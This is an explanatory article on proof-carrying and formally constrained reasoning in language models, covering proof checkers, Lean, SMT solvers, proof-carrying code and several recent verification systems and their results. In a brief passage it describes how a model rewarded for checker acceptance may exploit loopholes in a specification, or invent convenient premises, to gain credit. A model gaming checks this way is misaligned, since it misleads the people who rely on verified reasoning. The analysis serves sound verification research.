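# Proof-carrying and formally constrained reasoning in language models

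## Formal proofs, proof checkers and how language models write

Proof-carrying reasoning and formally constrained reasoning are methods for making a language model's output follow logical rules. In proof-carrying reasoning, the model attaches a *certificate* to a step, an answer or a proposed action. The certificate is a justification in a formal language, which a separate program, the *checker*, accepts or rejects by fixed rules. In formally constrained reasoning, software limits what the model can write as it writes. Both ideas are older than language models. They draw on proof assistants, the programs in which mathematicians and engineers have written machine-checked proofs since the 1970s, and on proof-carrying code, a 1996 scheme for running programs from untrusted sources.

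### Text from a probability distribution

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A sampling program draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. In constrained decoding, software sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before each draw.

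A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model generates both in the same way, one token at a time. Since each new token depends on the text already there, the chain serves as a scratchpad. The model can use a subtotal from an earlier line in a later step, even if the subtotal is wrong.

In the prompt "All birds can fly. A penguin is a bird. Therefore a penguin", the premises require the continuation "can fly", but a language model's training text contains many statements that penguins cannot fly. If the model gives "can" a probability of 0.6 and "cannot" 0.35 (invented numbers), about one draw in three yields a sentence that does not follow from the premises. Both continuations read equally well, and nothing in the generation process checks which one follows. Training can greatly raise the share of valid steps, but small error rates add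 up over a long chain. If each step were valid with probability 0.98, independently of the others, all the steps in a 50-step chain would be valid only 36% of the time. Real chains are less regular, because models sometimes correct their mistakes and a single uncorrected error can invalidate every step that depends on it.

Formal proofs make errors in plausible output visible. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) cites a finding from work on PALM, a system for the proof assistant Coq, that language models often produced a plausible outline of a proof but got the low-level details wrong. Tan also cites results on VERINA, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks with proofs, where OpenAI's o3 scored 72.6% on code correctness and 4.9% on complete proofs. Because o3 dates from 2025, these figures don't show what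 current systems can do, but they do show that a model can be much better at writing code than at proving it correct.

A chain's *faithfulness* is whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer. This is separate from validity, because every line of a chain can be valid even if the chain had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

### Valid steps and true premises

A *formal proof* is a finite list of formulas in a language with an exact grammar. Each line is either a premise (or an axiom) or follows from earlier lines by an *inference rule*, a pattern that permits a new line when lines of a certain shape are already present. The most familiar rule is implication elimination: from "if P then Q" and "P", write "Q". With a penguin named Pingu, the argument above becomes:

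1. For every x, if x is a bird, then x can fly. (premise)
2. Pingu is a bird. (premise)
3. If Pingu is a bird, then Pingu can fly. (from 1, with Pingu for x)
4. Pingu can fly. (from 2 and 3, by implication elimination)

Lines 3 and 4 are *valid steps*, meaning that their conclusions follow from their premises by the rules. Lines 1 and 4 are false, but a checker still accepts the proof because it only compares each line with the pattern of the rule that the line cites. It does not check facts about penguins. Logicians call a checker *sound* if it accepts only valid proofs, so a sound checker can accept a proof with a false conclusion if a premise is false.

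The opposite case, an invalid step in which every sentence is true, is easier to miss. An example is "All penguins are birds. Some birds live in Antarctica. Therefore some penguins live in Antarctica." If we replace "penguins" with "parrots", both premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. Someone who checks only whether each sentence in a chain of thought is true will accept this step, but a proof checker will reject it.

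### Searching and checking

A program checks a proof of this kind by making one comparison per line, so the work grows roughly with the length of the proof. A program searching for a proof has to choose the lines, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each line. The number of possibilities grows quickly even in propositional logic, where the statements are true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". As de Moura and Bjørner explain in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments of true and false. With 50 variables that makes about 10^15, yet anyone who receives one satisfying assignment can confirm it by substitution. Good solvers avoid most of the search and handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, though no known method is fast in every case. In first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there exists",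 no procedure can decide all cases. Checking can also take a long time, since even the shortest proof of a statement may be enormous.

An untrusted program of any complexity can search for a proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks the result. If the kernel and the axioms are right, a bug in the search can waste time or produce a proof that the kernel rejects, but it can't cause a false theorem to be accepted. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the aim as concentrating trust in code and rules small enough to inspect, rather than eliminating it. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to establish its claim.

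*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) contrasts two designs for proof assistants. Under the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, the system stores the full low-level proof, so a sceptic can write and run a separate checker. The LCF architecture, which goes back to the Edinburgh LCF system of the 1970s, stores no proof. Its programming language has a protected data type for theorems. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) explains that a program can create a value of that type only by applying inference rules to axioms or other theorems. Robin Milner, who led the work, had run out of computer memory when storing proofs. M. J. C. Gordon, whose history of the system Paulson quotes, compared the new design to a lecturer who wipes a small blackboard as he goes.

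An LCF-style system gives strong assurance to whoever runs it, but it produces nothing that an outsider could check. When someone else's software must verify the reasoning of an untrusted language model, the model needs to send a proof that the software can check.

### Lean and SMT solvers

Lean is the proof assistant that appears most often in work on language models. In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof is a term of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type. Users seldom write these terms by hand. They usually write *tactics*, short commands that transform the current goal. Given the hypothesis `h : a = b` and the goal `b = a`, the tactic `exact h.symm` proves the goal by the symmetry of equality. Lean expands the tactic into a full proof term and passes it to the kernel for checking, so bugs in tactics do not threaten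 soundness, as Lean's reference manual notes. Lean can also export its terms, and according to *What is the kernel?*, a guide to writing a proof checker, the kernel is small enough for a determined amateur to reimplement.

An *SMT solver*, such as Microsoft's Z3, decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. To test an inference, a user gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. "All birds can fly", "Pingu is a bird" and "Pingu cannot fly" cannot all be true, so "Pingu can fly" follows from the premises. The Antarctic premises can be true together with "no penguin lives in Antarctica", and the solver can return a *model*, a concrete situation in which they all are, as a counterexample. De Moura and Bjørner illustrate the mechanism with a formula stating that *a* is not at least 3, and that *a* is at least 3 or at least 5. A propositional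 search first treats "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" as unrelated variables and makes the first false and the second true. An arithmetic module rejects this combination, and the solver records the conflict as a new clause. The search then has no combinations left to try, so the formula cannot be true. On harder problems, a solver may also return "unknown".

In the programming language Dafny, the programmer writes code with annotations, such as what must hold after each pass through a loop, and an SMT solver fills in the routine logic. This leaves less for a model to write than an explicit Lean proof does. Tan cites the Vericoding benchmark, on which off-the-shelf models verified 82% of the Dafny tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, and attributes the gap more to how much proof work each environment requires than to the models' familiarity with the syntax. But an SMT solver is a large program, and all of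 it must be trusted unless it also outputs a proof that can be checked separately.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea that the producer should supply the proof comes from operating systems. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered a host running untrusted machine code in its kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Their main example was the packet filter, a short routine that inspects each incoming network packet and decides whether an application should receive it. A filter should be fast because it runs on every packet, and a malicious one could overwrite the host's memory.

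The host's designer begins by publishing a *safety policy*. In words, the filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, may branch only forward, and must leave certain registers alone. The formal version has three components: a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, a set of axioms and proof rules, and a precondition that the host promises to meet whenever it calls the filter. Part of the precondition reads, with r1 for the packet's address and r2 for its length in bytes:

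- r2 ≥ 64
- for every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then it is safe to read at r1 + i

The producer then writes the filter. Necula and Lee wrote four by hand in assembly language, between 8 and 47 instructions long. If one instruction loads the word at r1 + 8, the procedure in the policy, which works backwards from the last instruction, adds the condition "it is safe to read at r1 + 8" to the formula. To prove that condition, the producer substitutes 8 for i, checks that 8 is a multiple of 8 and less than 64, and applies implication elimination, as in the penguin example. The producer could not prove a load at r1 + 64 safe in this way, because the packet might be exactly 64 bytes long. The filter would have to check the packet's length first, and the branch would supply the missing hypothesis.

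Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, found the proofs in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help. The producer sends the code with the proof attached.

When the code arrives, the host recomputes the formula from it and checks that the attached proof proves this formula. The filter then runs with no further checks. The checker was about five pages of C, and the check took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds, thousands of times less than the search. The certified filters ran about ten times as fast as those of the standard method, which interpreted each filter and tested every memory access. For the filter that selected packets by port number, the time saved exceeded the time spent on the check after 1,200 packets, little more than a second of traffic on that network.

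The host derives the formula itself, so any altered code that passes the check is still safe. Changing the code almost always changes the formula, and the old proof doesn't prove the new formula. The host also doesn't need to verify who wrote the code. A digital signature would identify a program's origin, but people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

The main difficulty was finding the proofs. Loops require an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass, and Necula and Lee had to write theirs by hand. The trusted part stayed small in later work. The system in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) needed fewer than 2,700 lines for the logic, the definition of safety and the checker combined.

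### A language model as the producer

This scheme does not require the host to trust the producer, so the producer can be a language model. Most parts of the scheme then have an obvious counterpart in the language model setting.

| Proof-carrying code | With a language model as producer |
|---|---|
| Untrusted programmer | The model |
| Machine code | A reasoning step, an answer or a proposed action |
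| Attached safety proof | A certificate, from a single cited rule to a full Lean proof |
| Five-page checker | Lean's kernel, an SMT solver or a small program that matches rules |
| Formula that the host computes from the code | For programs, much the same; for ordinary language, a translation that no fixed procedure determines |
| Published safety policy | For ordinary language, none that the parties have agreed on |

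The last two rows are related. The host can compute what needs proving because each machine instruction has one defined meaning. To formalize a sentence like "the tenant gave reasonable notice", which has no single defined meaning, somebody has to choose the predicates, decide what counts as reasonable and list the background facts, and two competent translators may choose differently. If the model makes these choices, it picks the theorem as well as proving it, which Necula and Lee's design did not allow the producer to do.

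Proof assistants cannot ensure that a formal statement means what was intended. Paulson observes that a proof means nothing if the definitions and the statement are wrong, and that the match between a formal definition and real-world constraints is inherently imprecise. He complains of security proofs whose formal models seemed chosen to favour the desired result. Formalising a statement can be slow even when everyone agrees on its meaning. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a recent theorem of Peter Scholze's, expert mathematicians needed a month, by Tan's account, to put the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean.

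The blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) remarks that adversarial settings such as proof-carrying code place completely different demands on formal proofs than collaboration among mathematicians does. Lean's manual recommends extra precautions when a proof attempt may be malicious. A language model can be adversarial in this sense without malice. If its training rewards acceptance by a checker, exploiting a loophole in the specification earns the same reward as an honest proof.

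The missing policy matters more for some tasks than for others. When a person supplies a formal theorem or a program specification and the model supplies only the proof, the 1996 scheme has all its parts. A company's refund rules or a tax table may be regular enough for someone to write the policy once and reuse it. For a paragraph of legal or medical argument, most of the risk now comes from translating the sentences into formulas.

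## Reasoning steps that state their own justification

In proof-carrying code, one certificate covers a whole program. A chain of thought consists of many small inferences, and a developer can ask the model for a certificate for each one. If a step fails, the checker can report which one, and the steps before it remain usable.

### The parts of a proof-carrying step

A *proof-carrying step* is a record that gives a conclusion, the inference rule behind it and references to the premises that the rule uses. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, write it as

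a = (D, c, ρ)

where D is a set of identifiers for the premises, c is the conclusion as a formula and ρ is the name of the rule. Line 4 of the penguin proof has D = {2, 3}, c = "Pingu can fly" and ρ = implication elimination. Some formats also need parameters, such as "Pingu for x" in line 3. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, much like Necula and Lee's packet filters. A step there contains a rule, references to earlier steps and parameters, and the checker works out the conclusion itself.

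A checker accepts a step if it meets these conditions:

- Every identifier in D refers to a premise of the problem or to the conclusion of an earlier step that the checker has accepted.
- The conclusion c follows from the formulas that D refers to, without help from any others.
- The inference has the form of the rule ρ.

The checker must also decide by fixed rules, without querying the model. Steps can refer only to earlier steps, so a chain can't use a claim to support itself.

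Zhang and colleagues test the second condition by giving an SMT solver the cited formulas and the negation of c. This test alone does not limit the size of a step. A model could cite every premise and state the answer in one step, and the solver would accept it if the answer follows. A reader would learn that the answer is right but not why. Comparing each step with a named rule keeps the steps small.

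If every step is accepted, the answer follows from the problem's premises by induction. The first conclusion depends only on the premises, so it follows from them. Each later conclusion depends on premises and on conclusions that already follow from them, so it follows too, including the last one, which is the answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, this argument assumes that the formulas mean the same as the sentences, that the premises are consistent (contradictory premises entail everything), and that the parser, solver and rule checker work correctly.

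The solver is the easiest of these to test. Zhang and colleagues ran 31,588 steps written by versions of a small model through several tools. Z3 and another SMT solver, cvc5, agreed on all 30,934 steps that the software could process. The proof assistant Isabelle confirmed all 18,734 steps that Z3 had accepted, with proofs that passed its kernel. The tools all used the same parsed formulas, so their agreement is no evidence that the parser is correct.

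Software that shares no code with a certificate's producer should also be able to interpret the certificate. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) describes logic problem generators that export each problem with a certificate containing the proof, the steps essential to it and the background facts. An independent checker accepted all 540 certificates sampled from nine logics and detected every deliberate corruption that made a certificate invalid.

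### Other checks on a model's output

A plain chain of thought usually leaves out the inference rule behind each step, and often the premises too. When a model writes "therefore", the reader has to work out which earlier sentences the conclusion depends on, and a program would have to guess.

Many benchmarks check only the final answer. This is easy to do, but a model can reach a right answer through bad steps, especially if it only has to choose among a few candidates. Zhang and colleagues checked both answers and steps on FOLIO, a benchmark of logic problems in English. Before any training on proofs, the model Qwen3-8B answered 88.9% of the problems correctly, but only 64.5% of its steps followed from the premises they cited, and only 38.9% passed a check against the rule they named. The problems came with formal versions of the premises, so mistranslation can't explain this gap. The 38.9%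 may understate how much of the reasoning was sound, though, because a sound inference fails if it has the wrong rule name, and so does any step that relies on a rejected one.

Developers also train neural networks to score the steps of a solution. These networks can score any text, including arguments that nobody knows how to formalize, but their scores are predictions. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* studies this task using PAC learning, a branch of learning theory. PAC learning typically guarantees that a verifier trained on enough examples will, with high probability, make few errors on new examples from the same source. This guarantee covers the average error rate and no longer applies if the source changes, as it does when a model learns to write steps that the verifier scores highly. By contrast, a sound checker's guarantee applies to each certificate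 individually, regardless of who wrote it or why.

Cryptographers have also developed proofs that a particular model, identified by a fingerprint of its weights, produced a given output from a given input. A customer who pays for a large model could use such a proof to confirm that the provider did not substitute a cheaper model. The proof does not show that the model's reasoning is valid, and it would still hold if the model wrote that some penguins live in Antarctica because some birds do.

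Some systems write reasoning in the format of proof-carrying steps without guaranteeing that the steps are valid. In *VeryTrace* (2026), by Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, a language model rewrites a chain of thought as typed steps with declared premises. A program recomputes the arithmetic and checks that each reference points to an earlier claim. Each logical deduction must name either a schema, such as implication elimination or transitivity, or an unstructured fallback called "direct deduction". The format makes errors easier to locate, but a language model judges whether the deductions hold, so it can still accept an invalid one.

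When some steps have no certificate, the results should show which ones. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), on a formal language for scientific arguments, describes a checker that accepts an unproved strict inference only if a written policy allows it. The checker then reports the step as trusted rather than certified.

There are several ways to get formal steps from a model. VeriCoT and HERMES translate ordinary-language steps into logic, and LogicGuide restricts generation to steps that the rules permit. The model can also write the records itself.

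### Partial credit in Non-Axiomatic Logic

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PCRLLM*, trained small models to read a problem in English and answer with a chain of formal steps. They chose Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), a logic for reasoning from incomplete evidence. Its basic statement, "penguin → bird", means that penguins are a special case of birds. Each statement has a *frequency* f and a *confidence* c. If w⁺ is the amount of evidence for the statement and w⁻ the amount against it, then

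f = w⁺ / (w⁺ + w⁻)

c = (w⁺ + w⁻) / (w⁺ + w⁻ + 1)

The frequency f is the proportion of observations that support a statement, and the confidence c increases with the total number of observations. Eight observations for a statement and two against give f = 0.8 and c = 10/11, or about 0.91. With 80 for and 20 against, f is still 0.8 but c rises to about 0.99.

The record of one step contains two premises and a conclusion. With penguins in place of the meaningless labels, such as ID_3939, that Li and colleagues used, a deduction looks like this:

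| Field | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | bird | penguin | penguin |
| Relation | → | → | → |
| Object | flyer | bird | flyer |
| Frequency and confidence | 0.8, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.9 | computed by the rule |
| Evidential base | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
| Rule | | | deduction |

A claim's *evidential base* lists the input statements it was derived from. NAL forbids a step whose premises share an input, because the step would count the same evidence twice.

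Several NAL rules are not deductive. From "penguins are swimmers" and "penguins are birds", the induction rule permits "birds are swimmers", and the confidence value has to reflect how weakly the premises support it. A classical proof checker would therefore reject some steps that follow NAL's rules. The logic suits everyday language, where most general statements have exceptions, but following its rules is a weaker guarantee than deductive validity.

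Li and colleagues generated two-step problems, in which the conclusion of the first step is a premise of the second. Each problem contained the three premises needed and two distractors, in varied wording, with phrases such as "usually true" in place of exact frequencies. They graded the answers in three ways:

- *Single-step grading* compares each step's conclusion with those that a NAL reasoning engine draws from the same premises.
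- *Inter-step grading* compares the first conclusion with the premises of the second step, to see whether the chain holds together.
- *Ground-truth grading* compares the final conclusion with the known answer.

The grades are points for resemblance. A correct subject, object, relation, evidential base or rule name earns 5 points each, and the frequency and the confidence earn up to 25 each. A number within 0.05 of the right value gets full credit and one that is off by 0.2 or more gets none. In between, with d for the difference, the credit is

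25 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − (d − 0.05)/0.15))²

A frequency that is off by 0.1 thus earns 12.25 points. Under this weighting, a conclusion about the wrong subject with everything else right earns 70 of 75 points, or 93%. A checker would have to reject a step that concludes that parrots fly from premises about penguins. Partial credit is useful in training, where a model can learn from near misses, but a high grade does not establish that a step is valid.

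Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained three copies, each on 100 examples from a different third of the rule patterns, and tested all three on the same 100 problems covering every pattern. They compared the single models with two ways of combining them: picking the best of the three answers, and pairing the first step of one answer with the second step of another. They counted an answer as valid if its grade exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.9.

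Larger models did better, and recombining steps helped, though less for the largest model. But many settings stayed at or below a valid-answer ratio of 0.2, even under fairly loose thresholds. The larger models also made more formatting errors, such as unclosed brackets, which Li and colleagues repaired using DeepSeek R1, another language model.

These figures come from small 2024 models that had very little training and had each seen only a third of the patterns. The scoring is lenient in some ways but also harsh, because the overall grade is the product of the separate grades. If two steps, a link and a final answer each score 0.8, the overall grade is only 0.41. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what language models can learn, but it does show that a two-step chain in an unfamiliar logic is hard to write after a hundred examples.

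A larger weakness of the method is that the grading does not trace a step's premises back to the problem. A model could invent a convenient premise, apply a rule to it correctly and receive full marks for that step. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the user to accept or reject the premises by hand. The first condition in the definition above rules out invented premises, but only for problems that already have a numbered list of formal premises. VeryTrace reduces the risk by using a separate model call to extract the facts and constraints from the problem. That call does not include the chain of thought, so the chain of thought can't cause a constraint to be left out.

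### Arithmetic as a typed program

The *Curry–Howard correspondence*, named after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard, matches each proposition with a type and each proof of that proposition with a program of that type. This is why Lean can check a proof by checking a type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and implication elimination is applying that function to a proof of P. For example, if h has the type "Pingu is a bird → Pingu can fly" and b has the type "Pingu is a bird", then h(b) has the type "Pingu can fly".

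Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, applies the idea to GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. The steps use a small set of rules with types:

- Extract-Number turns text into a rational number.
- Compute-Add, Compute-Mul and Compute-Div turn two rational numbers into one.
- Therefore turns a rational number into an answer.

Numbers also have units, such as *count* or *usd* (dollars). A program can add two numbers only if they have the same unit, and multiplying a number by a dollar amount gives dollars.

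One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 single ones, and asks for the total. OpenAI's GPT-5 writes a program, which Perrier's software displays as follows:

- v1 = 6 [count], v2 = 20 [count], v3 = 67 [count]
- t1 = v1 × v2 = 120 [count]
- t2 = t1 + v3 = 187 [count]
- Therefore 187 [count]

The software turns this into a *typed reasoning graph* with one kind of node for values and another for rules. Arrows run from 6 and 20 through a multiplication node to 120, and from 120 and 67 through an addition node to 187. Both operations receive two numbers, as their types require, so the share of steps with satisfied preconditions is 2/2. The share with consistent units is also 2/2, and a path leads from the premises to the answer.

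A *gate* then decides whether to accept the run. The relaxed gate requires a path and satisfied preconditions for at least 30% of the steps. The strict gate requires a path, 80% for preconditions, 80% for units, and numerical consistency, which presumably means that the stated results match the operations. GPT-5 answers each question several times, and the system takes the most common answer among the accepted runs. It abstains if no run is accepted.

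The correspondence gives less support here than in Lean because the types are coarser. In Lean, the type of a proof is the full statement it proves. In Perrier's system, the type of the raspberry program is "rational number", with the unit "count". Suppose GPT-5 had added 6 and 20 instead of multiplying them and answered 93. Every operation would still receive two numbers with the same unit, the sums would be correct and the path would exist, so the strict gate would accept the run by the published rules. The relaxed gate does not require numerical consistency, so it would even accept 6 × 20 = 130.

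The gates can also reject good reasoning. In another of Perrier's examples, a man spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. GPT-5 labelled the 60 as a count instead of dollars, so the subtraction failed the unit check and the strict gate rejected the run, although the total of $940 was right. The subtraction was sound and only the label was wrong, but Perrier interprets the rejection as the gate catching an invalid operation.

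Both gates allow some steps to fail, which is harmless in a proof only if the answer does not depend on those steps. Zhang and colleagues trace the references backwards from the final answer and require every conclusion on the way to pass. Requiring a percentage of steps to pass can't replace this, since one failed step among ten may be the one that all the others use. Perrier's requirement that a path exist is also too weak, because an addition needs support for both of its inputs and a path only has to pass through one. In the spending example, the path even runs through the failed subtraction. A run that passes either gate therefore has some of the structure of a proof and may well be more likely to be right, but passing does not certify it as a proof. Perrier also presents acceptance as evidence of faithfulness, but concedes that the written steps may not drive the model's computation.

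### Where the gain in accuracy came from

Perrier tested the system on 199 GSM8K problems and compared it with GPT-5 giving only an answer. According to the results section, all methods used three samples per question.

| Method | Problems answered correctly | Problems with an accepted run | Accepted runs that were right | Rejected runs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.6% | | | |
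| Relaxed gate | 69.8% | 140 | 511 of 586 (87.2%) | 251 of 614 (40.9%) |
| Strict gate | 54.3% | 112 | 471 of 514 (91.6%) | 291 of 686 (42.4%) |

The rise from 19.6% to 69.8% combines any effect of certification with the effect of writing out the reasoning, because the baseline wrote none and the typed runs wrote out every operation. Before any gate is applied, 762 of the 1,200 typed runs are correct, or 63.5%, counting accepted and rejected runs together. On these figures, writing the calculation down accounts for about 44 of the 50 percentage points gained, although accuracy per run and accuracy per problem are not quite the same measure. The strict gate scores below 63.5% because the system abstains on the 87 problems that have no accepted run.

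Perrier's results section reports only the answer-only baseline. A more informative comparison would be with GPT-5 writing an ordinary chain of thought and voting over the same number of samples. Perrier's notebook lists such runs among its stages.

The gates separated good runs from bad ones by a large margin, 87.2% to 40.9%, and a system that can abstain when it is likely to be wrong is useful. At face value, 69.8% of 199 problems is 139, so the relaxed gate led to only one wrong answer in 140. However, type checking may not explain all of the separation. Perrier mentions that GPT-5's outputs were often cut off, and a truncated program is likely both to fail a gate and to be wrong. A simple test for complete output might have caught many of the same runs.

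The number of runs is a more serious difficulty. Three samples for each of 199 problems make 597 runs, but the table has 1,200, and Perrier does not explain the difference. The two columns for the relaxed gate also cannot describe the same three-sample experiment, because 140 problems with three runs each could supply at most 420 accepted runs, and the table has 586. The run-level figures may include extra samples or problems from other trials.

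One of Perrier's further tests adds to the doubt. When the system voted over all runs without a gate, accuracy fell to 35.7%. A vote over three runs goes wrong only if at most one run was right, so if 64.3% of the votes went wrong, the runs could have been right at most 57% of the time on average, which is less than the 63.5% in the table. Until someone reruns the experiment with consistent counts and a reasoning baseline, the experiment supports only the claim that well-formed programs are more often correct than malformed ones.

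### Proof sketches

A full formal proof avoids the problem of coarse types but requires the model to supply a lot of detail. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) proposes having the model write a structured outline and a small checker work out what remains to be proved.

Given a formal theorem, the language model writes a sketch whose nodes each contain a goal, a method (rewriting, case split, induction or contradiction), the facts it uses and any subgoals. The model can leave a subgoal as a *typed hole*, a gap labeled with the formula that belongs there. A trusted kernel then expands each node into *proof obligations*, the exact statements that, if true, make the node correct.

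To prove that the absolute value |x| is never negative, for instance, a model might propose a case split on whether x ≥ 0. The kernel would generate two obligations:

- If x ≥ 0, then |x| ≥ 0.
- If x < 0, then |x| ≥ 0.

The model can't omit the second case, because the kernel derives both cases from the method. The receiving side therefore computes what needs proving, as it does in proof-carrying code but not in the typed programs.

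The kernel proves simple obligations with its own rules and can send others to an external solver. It accepts the solver's result only if a separate trusted checker verifies the accompanying certificate. If an obligation fails, the kernel reports the node and the kind of failure, such as a missing lemma or an unmet precondition. The model then revises only that node and its subgoals, and the kernel reuses its stored results for the rest. The theorem counts as proved when no holes or obligations remain. An outline can be incomplete while the model is working on it, but an accepted outline has no failed steps, whereas a run that passes a percentage gate can still contain some.

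Kommuru and colleagues report that the system proved 92.21% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems. It also proved 58.25% on LeanDojo, which draws on Lean's mathematical library, and 44.62% on ProofNet, which covers university mathematics. For comparison, they list DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model built for Lean proofs, at 88.93% on miniF2F and 37.10% on ProofNet. But they do not name the language model that wrote the sketches or say how many attempts it had at each theorem. Both can greatly change a pass rate, so the figures can't show whether the sketches account for the higher scores. They give first-order logic with equality and integer arithmetic as an example of the logic used, but do not explain how the small kernel handles benchmarks written in Lean's much richer language.

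The design's trusted base is also larger than it first appears. Kommuru and colleagues initially list the kernel, the certificate checker and the store of finished proofs. Later they add the code that translates obligations into the solver's format, which they call a common source of subtle errors. If that code changes the meaning of an obligation, the solver can return a valid certificate for the wrong statement. This code translates between two formal languages, both exactly defined. A problem stated in English needs another translation before the sketch can start, and English lacks such exact definitions.

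## Translating ordinary-language steps into logic and checking them

A model can reason in ordinary language while separate software translates each step into logic and checks the result, so the model does not have to write its own certificates. This works with any model that writes a chain of thought, and it puts no limits on what the model can write. But the check is only reliable if the translation is accurate, and the translation is usually written by a language model too. Researchers call automatic translation into a formal language *autoformalization*. A translation has *fidelity* if it means the same as the original sentence. A proof checker can't test for this.

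### Three possible results for a translated step

Suppose that Alice scores above Bob, Charlie scores below Alice, and Diana scores above Charlie. Does Diana score above Bob? A model might write: "Alice is above Bob and Charlie, and Diana is above Charlie, so Diana is above Bob." With one number per person, the premises become a > b, c < a and d > c, and the conclusion becomes d > b. Here are two sets of scores that satisfy all three premises:

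| Alice | Bob | Charlie | Diana | Does Diana score above Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| 90 | 80 | 60 | 70 | No |

The premises therefore entail neither "yes" nor "no", so the right answer is "can't tell". An SMT solver reaches this result with two queries. The first, the usual test for entailment, combines the premises with the negated conclusion, d ≤ b, and the solver finds a solution like the one in the second row. The second combines the premises with the conclusion, d > b, and the solver finds a solution like the one in the first row. If the second query had no solution, the conclusion would contradict the premises.

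Steps that the stated premises neither prove nor contradict are the hard case in ordinary text, because people often leave out premises they expect the reader to supply. If the problem also included the premise that Charlie beat Bob, the model's step would follow. A useful checker has to look for such missing premises without inventing them.

### How VeriCoT checks a chain

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, apply these tests to chains of thought about law, medicine and simple logic puzzles. Their software keeps a set of established formulas, which starts empty, and goes through the steps in order:

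1. A language model translates the step into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for SMT solvers, using the vocabulary declared so far. If the vocabulary is too small, another prompt adds new predicates or constants and the model tries again, up to three times. If this fails, the step is *untranslatable*.
2. Z3 tests whether the established formulas entail the negation of the step. If they do, the step is a *contradiction*.
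3. Z3 tests whether the established formulas entail the step. If they do, the step joins them.
4. If neither test succeeds, a language model proposes supporting premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The software translates them and discards any that conflict with the established formulas. If the remaining premises are enough to entail the step, they join the set along with it. If not, the step is *ungrounded*.

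A chain passes only if every step passes. In Feng and colleagues' main example, a child born in 2005 lives with his parent, and a benefits rule covers children under 21 who live with a parent. One step in the chain is that the child is at most 18 in 2023. No earlier step gives his age, so the model supplies the commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.

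Feng and colleagues write that the software would report a contradiction if the step had put the child's age at "at most 15". By their definitions it would not, because a ten-year-old is both at most 18 and at most 15. The commonsense premise sets only an upper limit, so Z3 would find the step consistent but unsupported, and the software would label it "ungrounded" unless the model also supplied a lower limit.

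VeriCoT's labels depend on which premises it has already translated. In one puzzle, a chain correctly concluded that a mouse visits a rabbit, but it also included the claim that no eating takes place except that the mouse eats the tiger. VeriCoT labelled this step ungrounded. The translated claim contradicts the puzzle, which states that the rabbit eats the dog, but VeriCoT had not extracted that sentence as a premise. VeriCoT never compares a chain with the whole document, so a chain about tax law could pass even if it omits an exception stated two paragraphs later.

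The search for premises could also let an unsupported step pass in the Alice and Diana problem. To support "Diana is above Bob", a model could propose "Charlie is above Bob". This premise is consistent with the others and makes the step follow from them, so Z3 would accept the step. The only remaining safeguard is an optional check in which another language model judges whether the source supports each premise. When Feng and colleagues ran this check on VeriCoT's premises, the judge approved 87% to 96% of those attributed to the context and 84% to 93% of those attributed to common sense, depending on the dataset.

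### What a pass predicts

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three datasets. ProofWriter contains puzzles made of short facts and rules, like the one about the mouse. BioASQ pairs biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about US tax statutes. The last column below is derived from their other figures.

| Dataset | Test questions | Chains that passed | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, passed chains | Right answers, failed chains |
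|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

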